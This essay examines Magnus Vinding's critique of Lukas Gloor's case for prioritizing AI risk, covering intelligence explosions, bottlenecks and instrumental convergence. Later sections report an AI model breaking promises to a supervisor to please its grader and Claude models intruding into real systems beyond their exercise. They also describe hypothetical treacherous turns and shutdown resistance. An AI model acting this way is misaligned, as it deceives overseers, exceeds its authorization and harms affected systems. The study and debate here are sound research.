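# Magnus Vinding's 2018 critique of prioritizing AI risk among altruists

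## What argument does the essay answer, and what does it claim?

In September 2018 the writer Magnus Vinding published a long essay on his website, *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. It goes paragraph by paragraph through Lukas Gloor's 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, and disputes most of it. Vinding opens by expressing his deepest respect for Gloor. Both want above all to reduce suffering, but they disagree about whether focusing on artificial intelligence is the best way to do so.

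Vinding has a degree in mathematics from the University of Copenhagen, and his books include *Suffering-Focused Ethics*. In 2020 he co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which he left in 2026 to do independent research. Gloor worked at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin, later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk.

### The common ground

Vinding and those he answers both write for readers in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and reasoning, how to help others as much as they can with their money and time. They therefore have to compare causes. To "prioritize" AI is to put it ahead of farmed animals, global poverty and everything else an altruist might work on, so showing that AI matters is not enough to justify prioritizing it.

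Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give reducing suffering priority over other aims, such as creating happiness. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes several reasons people hold such views. Some hold that the worse off someone is, the more it matters to help them. Others think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, or that happiness is only the absence of suffering. Another common intuition is that making existing people better off matters more than adding new happy ones. Someone with this intuition would help a million people in pain rather than bring ten million happy people into existence.

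Such a person will find one familiar argument for AI safety rather weak, namely that human extinction would forfeit an astronomical number of happy lives. They worry instead about s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Suffering could reach that scale because space could support so many minds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> of them, and if even a small fraction lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would far exceed that of history's wars, plagues and slaughterhouses. Sotala and Gloor also say that a risk merits work only if the outcome is severe enough, it has some reasonable probability, and people can do something about it. Vinding doesn't dispute the severity, but he doubts the probability of the particular route to disaster that Gloor describes, and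 he doubts that working on it is a better use of effort than working on other things.

Gloor first wrote his essay in November 2016 and last updated it in August 2019, so Vinding answered an earlier text than the one now online. Vinding quotes every paragraph of the body, so the two versions can be compared, and the differences are small. The current version uses the institute's new name, and in a few added asides Gloor grants that minds in a future run by AI could be happy as well as miserable. He also added a sentence about how humans dominate other animals to the opening definition, which bears on the dispute about "intelligence" below.

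### Gloor's chain of steps

Gloor argues that altruists should focus first on "superintelligence," a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for AI systems vastly smarter than human experts in virtually all respects.

1. Human-level AI is plausible this century. In a survey that Gloor cites, the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave a median date of 2050 for even odds of it. If nobody manages to program it from scratch, engineers might eventually copy a human brain into software.
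2. Humans are not at peak intelligence. Natural selection favoured copying genes rather than thinking well, and it worked under awkward constraints, such as the size of head that a mother can safely deliver. Computers can fill warehouses, pass signals millions of times faster than nerves do, and run as many copies of a program as the hardware allows.
3. The passage beyond the human level could be rapid. Once AI systems help to improve AI systems, each version could build a better successor, perhaps going from subhuman to vastly superhuman in well under a year.
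4. A superintelligence is indifferent to human well-being by default, because greater intelligence adds power to pursue a goal without changing the goal. Gloor's deliberately silly example is a superintelligent spam filter, which concludes that the safest way to reduce spam is to take control of the planet and kill everything that could try to trick it.
5. It protects itself and its goals, and it gathers resources, since these are useful means to almost any end. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence.
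6. The search for resources takes it into space, where its machinery might include minds that suffer. Gloor mentions sentient robot workers, simulations that replay millions of years of evolution, and wars between spacefaring civilizations. His precedent is factory farming, which multiplied the number of animals that people make suffer.
7. Its stable goals make it the best lever on the future. Laws, norms and institutions drift or collapse, while a superintelligence might keep the same goals for millions or billions of years, so whoever influences those goals early has an effect that lasts.

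Gloor wants altruists to choose projects by their long-term consequences, above all their effect on futures ruled by superintelligent AI. This does not require everyone to become an AI safety engineer, and his tentative proposals include raising awareness of suffering-focused ethics, anti-speciesism (the rejection of discrimination by species) and the possible suffering of "weird" minds.

Gloor does not present every link in his argument as equally strong. He says only that nobody can rule out the rapid transition, calls the arguments for it speculative, and allows that a slower one could take years or decades. He later claims that a superintelligence would "almost inevitably" see humans as a potential threat, but this is consistent with his earlier caution because the later claims are conditional on the earlier ones. His case therefore depends heavily on the stakes. He expects most future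 suffering to come from a few rare scenarios in which things go very wrong, much as a few very large wars account for most war deaths. To answer him, a critic has to do more than show that his scenario is improbable. The critic has to argue that it is too improbable to prioritize even given the stakes, or that other futures have comparable stakes.

### Vinding's reply

Vinding responds that the main argument for prioritizing AI risk is not plausible, and that altruists have not thought carefully enough about opportunity cost, the good that the same money and effort would have done elsewhere. He disputes the rapid passage to superintelligence, since machines have long helped to build better machines without runaway growth. He also disputes the picture of one system that pursues one goal and overpowers everyone else. On opportunity cost, he points to space settlement directed by humans. He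 thinks this is more likely than settlement by an AI that has escaped human control, and that it could go just as horribly wrong.

The two halves of the argument are independent. Someone who finds Gloor's chain of reasoning fairly convincing could still accept that human-driven colonization deserves equal attention. Vinding also has a lighter burden of proof, because Gloor argues that AI is where altruists can expect to do the most good, while Vinding only has to show that nobody has good enough grounds to be confident of that.

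Vinding means the "perhaps" in his title seriously. He names no rival cause that ought to come first. He asks for more foundational research into what altruists should prioritize, and he suspects that many serious risks have not occurred to anyone yet. He is tentative about how to rank causes but not about the AI takeover scenario itself, which he calls "extremely unlikely."

Vinding also concedes a good deal. He writes that AI "undoubtedly poses many serious risks" and that Gloor's scenario may deserve some priority, even significant priority, alongside many others. He accepts that computers already beat people at countless cognitive tasks and will beat them at more, and he agrees completely that altruists should choose projects by their long-term consequences. He endorses nearly everything on Gloor's list of proposals, so the two could do much the same work for different reasons. He adds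 that wider concern for suffering looks even more valuable once human-driven futures are considered.

One of Vinding's complaints is about what Gloor counts as an AI scenario. Gloor's introduction includes any future in which some outgrowth of information technology, perhaps combined with biotechnology and perhaps spread over several interacting systems, has replaced biological human minds as the dominant force. Vinding finds such a future very plausible, but he objects that saying altruists should try to influence it is hardly different from saying they should try to influence the long-term future. Most of Gloor's essay concerns something far narrower, a fast, software-driven rise that ends with one system in charge. Vinding says this comes close to a motte and bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

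I think he is right on this point, or at least right that the broad definition makes the narrow scenario seem more plausible than it should. He explained this in a later post, *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* In such a future, power might belong to machine-learning software, emulated brains, or humans who had gradually upgraded themselves until their intelligence was mostly artificial, and the change might take decades or even centuries.

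The essay is part of Vinding's sustained argument about the future of AI. *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016; new edition 2024) argued that thinking clearly about that future requires clarity about what "intelligence" means. In 2017 he compiled *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List*. "FOOM" is slang for a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than about a year. He made the list because believers in FOOM had written whole books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, while sceptics had mostly written blog posts. He kept adding to it until November 2023. He does not endorse everything on it, and he thinks some of the psychologist Steven Pinker's arguments are bad enough to make the sceptics look ignorant.

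### Two senses of "intelligence"

The idea Vinding's essay relies on most comes from that book. He distinguishes cognitive ability, which is skill at mental tasks, from goal-achieving ability, which is the power to achieve a wide range of goals. In humans, goal-achieving ability also depends on tools, bodies, culture and the economy. He attributes most of his disagreement with Gloor to confusion between the two abilities, and the rest to differences over facts.

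Gloor defines intelligence as "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition he takes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg once collected seventy-one definitions of intelligence, according to *Playing Taboo with Intelligence*, and this one combines the features that recurred most. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, instead called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a phrase that Matuschak, in his notes *Rich Sutton – The Definition of Intelligence*, takes from an essay by Sutton. McCarthy's definition makes intelligence only part of the ability to achieve goals, and this is the distinction that interests Vinding.

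Vinding argues that Gloor defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but then argues about cognitive ability. For example, to explain why natural selection left so much room for improvement above the human level, Gloor says that intelligence takes a lot of metabolic energy, but switches to "cognitive abilities" in the same sentence. He adds that if our ancestors had evolved larger heads, the additional deaths in childbirth would have outweighed the gains in intelligence. Here "intelligence" can only mean brainpower, because the ability to achieve goals isn't tied to head size.

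Vinding argues that the passage undermines its author's case. If evolution often favored longer teeth, stronger muscles or a prettier face over more intelligence, then advanced cognition was often a poor way to reach a goal, and it may still be a poor thing to spend all one's resources on. He says the example "clearly proves the point", but it proves less than that. Surviving and breeding in one niche is a narrow goal, whereas Gloor's definition concerns a wide range of environments. Brains are more likely than long teeth to be useful across such a range.

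Gloor also distinguishes raw brainpower from brainpower plus education. To show that intelligence comes in degrees, he imagines a scale with rats at 100, chimpanzees at 350, the "village idiot" at 400, the average human at 500 and Einstein at 750. A footnote offers a compressed scale, on which Einstein scores 253, only 13 points more than the village idiot, and chimpanzees score 200. He explains that the compressed scale gives more weight to innate cognitive algorithms, while the main one reflects what those algorithms yield after a lifetime of learning and practice with tools. Vinding's objection still applies, because both scales rank individual minds, and most of what humans can do depends on machines and institutions that no individual mind contains.

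The charge describes Gloor's wording fairly, but it is incomplete as a refutation because Gloor has an obvious reply, which is that cognitive ability tends to bring the other kind of ability with it. He makes this reply briefly in the current version of his essay, where he observes that humans, as the most intelligent animal, completely dominate the others whenever interests conflict. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* states it more bluntly: intelligence "is exactly what has always given humans dominion over animals".

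Vinding answers that brains alone did not make humans dominant. Long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neocortical neurons as humans and have built nothing. People also had dexterous hands, an upright walk and vocal cords, and he thinks humanity would be almost helpless if it lacked any one of these. In his essay on the analogy between chimpanzees and humans, he adds language, a strong tendency to learn from others, and cooperation, which together let each generation build on what earlier ones had worked out. This is a good argument against crediting human dominance to individual cleverness, but I find it weaker when applied to AI, because a system that learns from human writing starts with much of that inherited knowledge and can use many of the tools people have built.

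The charge does establish that Gloor's argument needs a premise he never defends. His claims about room for intelligence above the human level and about software that improves software require only cognitive ability, but his claims about defeating human resistance, settling space and holding power for millions of years require the ability to get things done in the physical world. He has to show that cognitive ability converts into this practical ability far enough and fast enough.

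Vinding later treated the question as one of degree in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, where he asks how much of the ability to achieve goals consists of cognitive ability, and whether human brainpower is by far the main bottleneck to growth or one among many. He thinks the share is rather modest. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he writes in the 2018 essay, cars would drive no faster and power stations would deliver no more energy. Gloor can accept this about the first day and still ask what would change over the following decade.

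## Could AI that improves AI cause runaway growth?

Vinding answers that cleverer people might improve their machines faster over the following decade, but only until they reached physical limits. He writes that most machines and power stations already reach 15 to 40 percent of the efficiency that physical law allows. A machine at 15 percent can become at most 6.7 times as efficient, and one at 40 percent at most 2.5 times. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), Vinding added that electric pumps and motors are already about 90 percent efficient, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

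Vinding disputes the rapid self-improvement in Gloor's third step, which Gloor and others call an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, so it would be "the last invention that man need ever make."

The efficiency argument is a weak objection to this. Efficiency limits cap how much work a machine gets out of a unit of fuel, but people can build more machines, and thinking need not take much energy, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Vinding grants that people could build more power plants, but points out that building them would depend on the machines and energy already available. So his case depends on how slowly the physical economy grows and whether AI progress is limited by that growth.

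### Machines that already improve machines

Vinding disagrees with Gloor that something new begins when AI systems join in AI research, because he thinks the process began long ago. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding (2020) borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its chips with large teams of people and computers. Better chips make better computers, which run finer simulations and take over more of the design work, so the next chips are even better. Yet Intel's growth has slowed, like that of most large technology companies. Vinding concludes that whether intelligence can explode is basically the same question as whether the economy can.

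Intel is a good counterexample to the idea that a feedback loop must accelerate. But Vinding's choice of measure favors his case. Intel's growth as a company slowed, while computing power, as he says himself, grew exponentially for decades. Intel is also a poor guide to what would happen if people were no longer part of the loop. Faster computers never made its engineers think faster, so the human share of the work held back the rest. An AI that could do that share would remove this limit.

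Vinding replies that human slowness has not been the main limit on progress. Simulations run overnight while the engineers sleep, and the project often waits for computing power rather than ideas. He argues that if the world suddenly had a million times as many programmers, chip production and energy would soon limit what they could do.

### What a bottleneck costs

Vinding gives the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi. He guesses that if a team of sped-up digital brains had worked on its hardware, the work would have gone somewhat faster, but "hardly anywhere close to twice as fast," because miners would still have had to dig up the materials and factories would still have had to assemble the chips.

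A hypothetical example, not from Vinding, shows how a bottleneck limits the gain from faster AI. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days of the work 100 times faster but cannot speed up the other 20. The project then takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise the gain above fivefold, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

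Vinding's bottlenecks rule out unlimited speed, but progress could still be fast enough to be very disruptive. At a 4.8-fold speedup, a decade of progress would take 25 months. The slow part could also shrink from 20 days if simulations replaced some physical tests or engineers designed around a scarce material. Halving it would cut the project to 10.8 days, a 9.3-fold speedup.

Runaway growth requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, so a one-time speed-up is not enough. Suppose, again for illustration, that every doubling of AI's ability doubles the research it can do.

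- If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then just under 7. An endless series of them would fit into four years if no physical limit intervened.
- If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, they take 12 months, then 18, then 27. Progress slows down even though machines do all the work.

So the dispute depends on how quickly research gets harder. Gloor calls it an empirical question whether self-improvement would be steep enough to continue. Vinding's 2021 essay cites work on whether ideas are getting harder to find. The philosopher David Thorstad supports Vinding's side in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that the case for an explosion rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not adequately supported.

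### What happens when AI joins AI research

Researchers can now observe some of this directly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. It examined internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain it.

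The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasons for crediting AI with most of the change.

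Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, has estimated how much extra research labor doubling the pace of progress implies. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If both had contributed equally to past growth and compute kept growing at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a range of two to three times.

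She then assumes a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, with labor and computing power for experiments equally important:

research progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

Because the speed of progress grows with the square root of labor, progress that is two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates that the increase needed by now is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

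Her equal weighting is an assumption, and so is the idea that extra labor can always make up for missing experiments. In her formula, 100 times the labor gives 10 times the progress, and 10,000 times the labor gives 100 times the progress, with no upper limit. A stricter model, which economists call Leontief production, allows no such substitution. It came up in a discussion of Thomas Kwa's analysis of how much faster Anthropic's staff write code. If other work used to take half their time and nothing can replace it, instant coding would at most double their output. Vinding's argument about mining and transport assumes something close to this stricter model.

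Cotra's numbers partly support each side. If she is right, ten times the labor only doubles progress, which is the kind of diminishing returns Vinding expected. But progress did double without a matching jump in the growth of compute, which should have been very hard if AI progress were tied to hardware as closely as Vinding claimed.

Whether the acceleration will cause further acceleration is much less certain. Cotra says that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But she also says discoveries keep getting harder, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. A single year at double speed is consistent with either of the invented series above. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Vinding had a longer period in mind.

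OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by mid-August its research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every human workday. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans had worked. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep up with its measures of activity. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks, and it names computing power as another limit.

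One episode in the same report supports Vinding's view that computing power is scarce. In August, new security rules cut the computing power researchers used for one class of models by 59 percent within a week. The researchers quickly used more on other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

OpenAI's experience counts against another of Vinding's points. He doubted that digital researchers would be a good use of chips that could otherwise run simulations and design software. He reasoned that companies would use their hardware that way only if it was among the most efficient uses available. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at list prices.

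### How far above us is the ceiling?

Vinding also suspects that the best humans are already close to the limit in many skills, and he uses chess as an example. On the Elo scale, which measures players' relative strength, a beginner has about 800 points and an "Expert" has 2000 to 2199. Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3600. Carlsen would then be roughly as far below perfection as an Expert is below Carlsen, with a beginner far below both players. Vinding finds it plausible that other complex skills follow the same pattern, especially those that people evolved to do well, such as dealing with one another.

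A gap of 718 points is small only beside the distance from a beginner to Carlsen. The Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

where *d* is the difference in rating and a draw counts as half a point. For 718 points this comes to about 98 percent. In a hundred games Carlsen could hope for three or four draws and would lose the rest. Vinding's own comparison ought to have warned him, since nobody would call a match between Carlsen and an Expert close.

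The figure of 3600 is also shaky. Lists that rate chess programs against one another already put the strongest at around that level or higher, which would make them perfect players if the scale matched the one for human ratings. The two scales needn't match, because the formula uses only rating differences. Adding 500 points to everyone in a group of players changes none of its predictions for games within the group, and programs and people rarely play each other, so few games connect the two scales. The 98 percent is therefore an implication of Vinding's numbers, not a measurement of how Carlsen would do.

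Even an exact figure would be weak evidence about research. Two perfect chess players would almost certainly draw every game, so extra skill eventually stops winning games, whereas a scientist who has solved one problem can start on another. Chess ratings also don't measure a program's cost or how many copies of it can run. A company can run as many copies as its computers allow, and the case for an intelligence explosion depends on the number of copies and their speed as much as on how capable each one is.

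Vinding has a better point about how long computers took to master chess. They first beat beginners in the 1950s and the world champion only in 1997, after a millionfold increase in computing power. If other skills were like that, AI would take decades to go from beating beginners to beating the best humans.

### Passing through the human range

General-purpose AI has since moved through much of that range far faster. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver over the internet, so it does not measure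 how quickly AI would speed up a mine or a chip factory.

Another measure is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a person. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that this length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, though its author expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By November, such abilities were also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

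In 2018 Vinding listed things that humans could do and computers could not, among them "having meaningful conversations with other humans" and learning fast from a few examples. Language models can now hold long conversations about almost anything and pick up a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt. He also listed experiencing feelings, but no performance test can settle whether a machine does that. The list described computers as they were in 2018, so he was not wrong to make it. But he also doubted that learning by trial and error would bring machines significantly closer to the full range of human abilities, and that doubt now looks mistaken for cognitive abilities.

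His expectation that abilities would arrive piecemeal has held up better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. People are still needed, so the bottleneck argument applies to whatever the agents do badly.

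### Did hardware slow down, and does software follow it?

Vinding's 2021 essay made several claims about hardware that could be checked against later data. He wrote that the growth in computing power used for the largest AI training runs "does not appear to have continued after 2018." He thought much of the earlier growth was unsustainable, and pointed out that DeepMind's losses had risen from $154 million in 2016 to $572 million in 2018. He also noted that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers had fallen far behind the trend they had followed until about 2013.

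If there was a pause in training runs, it was short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, against about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> for GPT-3, released in 2020. Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but far from stagnation. Vinding was expecting the end of Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, but Moore's law mattered less than he thought because companies could buy far more chips and design them specially for AI.

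Vinding anticipated the objection that software might advance without hardware, and answered that growth in software "seems largely determined by growth in hardware." However, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Yet he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work. Vinding was right that software progress depends on hardware, but wrong to infer that the two must grow at a similar pace.

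### The missing explosion in the economy

The economic record fits Vinding's view better. In 2018 he called it "most dubious" that even a highly capable AI would double growth rates across the board. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, found that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Total output grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Part of that growth came from business spending on building AI, which counts as output whether or not the AI later raises productivity.

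These figures show that no explosion has reached the American economy, but they don't rule out a future one, because Gloor's scenario would look much the same at this stage. AI systems would first speed up AI research, which employs few people, and would transform farming or construction only later. Vinding obscures this possibility by equating an intelligence explosion with an economic one. AI can become much better at research while national output grows at an ordinary rate, as happened in 2026. If AI outperformed people at most mental work for a long period and growth stayed ordinary, that would be much stronger evidence for his view.

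### One in a thousand

Gloor worries most that a self-improving AI will become strong enough to defeat humanity and decide what happens from then on. Vinding writes that Gloor's reasoning gives no grounds for thinking this more likely than, "say, one in a thousand", a rough figure that he does not calculate.

Vinding's estimate of one in a thousand combines the chance that an AI improves itself very rapidly with the chance that it then defeats everyone else. Someone who puts the first chance at one in ten must put the second at one in a hundred to reach the same total. In 2018, a reader who found runaway growth almost incredible could arrive at Vinding's estimate for that reason alone. This is harder now that research at a leading AI company runs at about twice its earlier pace, probably in large part because of AI. Someone who keeps his estimate has to rely more on the difficulty of overpowering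 everyone else.

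## Would a highly capable AI seek power, and could it prevail?

An AI would overpower everyone else only if it had a reason to try. Gloor argues that it would have one, based on instrumental convergence, a thesis he takes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012).

The superintelligent spam filter in his example first considers reasoning with the spammers. That would fail because some people send spam just to annoy others, so the filter decides on a takeover. It may understand why people object to a takeover, but their objections don't affect the amount of spam.

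Gloor names four means that would serve almost any goal:

- Survival. A filter that someone has switched off blocks no spam, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence.
- Unchanged goals. The AI judges every plan by the goal it has now. If programmers gave it a different goal it would stop fighting spam, which by its present standard would be a disaster.
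- Greater intelligence. Better algorithms, more hardware and more copies of itself would all make it better at its task.
- Resources. Gloor expects AI systems to be maximizers, which never regard a goal as achieved. An AI that was 99.99 percent sure of success might use a galaxy's computing power to become 99.991 percent sure.

He also expects an AI to be indifferent to human welfare unless its designers deliberately make it care, because most possible minds would lack whatever makes moral appeals work on people.

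The argument contains three separate claims: that a highly capable AI would have such goals, that it would act on them, and that it would win. An AI could have the goals without acting on them. Gloor himself describes one that pretends to cooperate while it is weak, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn."

### Would it have such goals?

Vinding objects that the thesis assumes a unified mind, in which every ability serves one or a few supreme goals. He expected machine competence to come mostly from many programs that each do their own job well. He points out that people don't usually think of a program like AlphaZero as a mind.

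He also doubts that an AI's supreme goal would stay supreme. Omohundro imagined a chess robot that gathers resources to play better chess. The robot would need many subsystems to work out that resources would help and then to get them. Some of these would have their own subgoals, such as keeping the whole machine running. Vinding asks whether the subgoals might override the goal of playing good chess if it ever got in their way. Human drives compete like this, and a person's ultimate goals are just the drives that usually prevail.

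This is a good objection to the idea that an AI's goals would stay fixed, and therefore to Gloor's hope that whoever shapes them early can influence the next million years. But it is a poor objection to the idea that an AI would seek power, because the subgoals that take over in Vinding's example are about preserving the machine. A robot that had given up chess to keep itself running would resist shutdown at least as hard as before.

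Philosophers have since examined how much follows from an agent simply having goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He found that it would favor options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or keep more choices open for later. He did not find that it would favor the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and he concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

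A made-up case shows why keeping choices open matters. One door leads to a single outcome, another leads to a choice among three, and the agent ranks the four outcomes at random. Its favorite is behind the second door three times out of four. Shutdown is like the first door, because a system that is off makes no more choices. But the odds depend on how finely one divides up the outcomes, and nothing in the example gives the agent a reason to kill anyone. The preferences of real systems are also not random, because companies try hard to choose them.

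Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) defends more of the thesis. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But the claim may not be very useful for predicting what an agent will do, because one often can't tell which of its options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. He thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

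### Would it act on them?

Tarsney's last point implies that the decision to act depends on the chance of winning. Relatedly, Vinding thinks an attempt at world domination would be a very bad bet for the spam filter.

A hypothetical spam filter illustrates when Vinding is right. Suppose the filter blocks 99 percent of spam if it obeys people, all of it if it takes over the world, and none if it tries to take over and fails, because people switch it off. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. This holds even for a maximizer built to pursue the last hundredth of a percent, because a failed attempt would lose the 99 percent it could have blocked by obeying.

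The result is very different for a goal without a ceiling. If obedience lets an AI make a million paperclips and world control would let it make a trillion, trying to take control is worthwhile at any chance of success above one in a million. Gloor's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that always wants more of something than for one with a modest task. It is also stronger if people are likely to switch off or retrain the AI anyway, since the AI then has less to lose.

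Vinding also disputes Gloor's remark that the filter would have no motive to think through people's moral arguments. He replies that any agent would have one, because other people's views affect what it can get done. This is true but not very reassuring, because an AI that studies human objections only to get around them is what Gloor is worried about.

### Is competence harder to build than direction?

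Gloor's scenario requires people to build an extremely capable system before they know how to direct it. Vinding thinks making a system capable is harder than directing it. Every version of AlphaZero had winning as its goal, and the hard part was making it good at that. He expects developers to direct each new ability as it arrives. He also expects markets to demand software that does what people want, so what the economy produces "by default" would at least behave as if it cared about human welfare.

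Go is a convenient example for him because its rules determine who has won, whereas no rule determines whether software is what its user really wanted. Developers often use automated graders to score a model's work during training, and the model may learn to produce work that scores well instead of work that users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking, in which a model follows its grader rather than its developers. Such a model behaves identically to one that follows its developers as long as the grader and the developers favor the same behavior. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of one model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty.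 The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The researchers ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when trained to believe the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when trained to believe the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
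|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless questions of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main coding tests.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe a finished product. The figures still count against Vinding's expectation, because training produced an aim that neither the developers nor their customers had asked for, and more training strengthened it. They are much weaker evidence that a model has a single supreme goal. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that a model can have in some settings and lack in others, and their method does not show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

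Developers can correct some of this. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also reduced misbehavior on it, but did not improve the results of separate audits. Training can therefore improve conduct in situations quite different from the training cases, but a good test score doesn't show that this has happened.

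### What current models have done

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and to continue the exercise even when this could do harm. One model stopped when it realized its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

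Vinding thought it extremely difficult to make a competent machine pursue a particular goal insistently. That view is hard to defend now that these models have kept working on their exercises for 10 to 34 hours. One of them looked for money to pay for something it needed, a small example of an AI seeking resources as a means to an end.

But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Gloor's filter also starts with an ordinary assignment but, unlike the systems in these incidents, goes on to secure its own future and remove anyone who might interfere. The incidents show that a system can do harm by pursuing a task recklessly, without seeking power.

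Evidence of this kind can't settle what a much more capable system would do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that was both pervasive and undetected. Misalignment is a mismatch between a model's aims and the ones its developers intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

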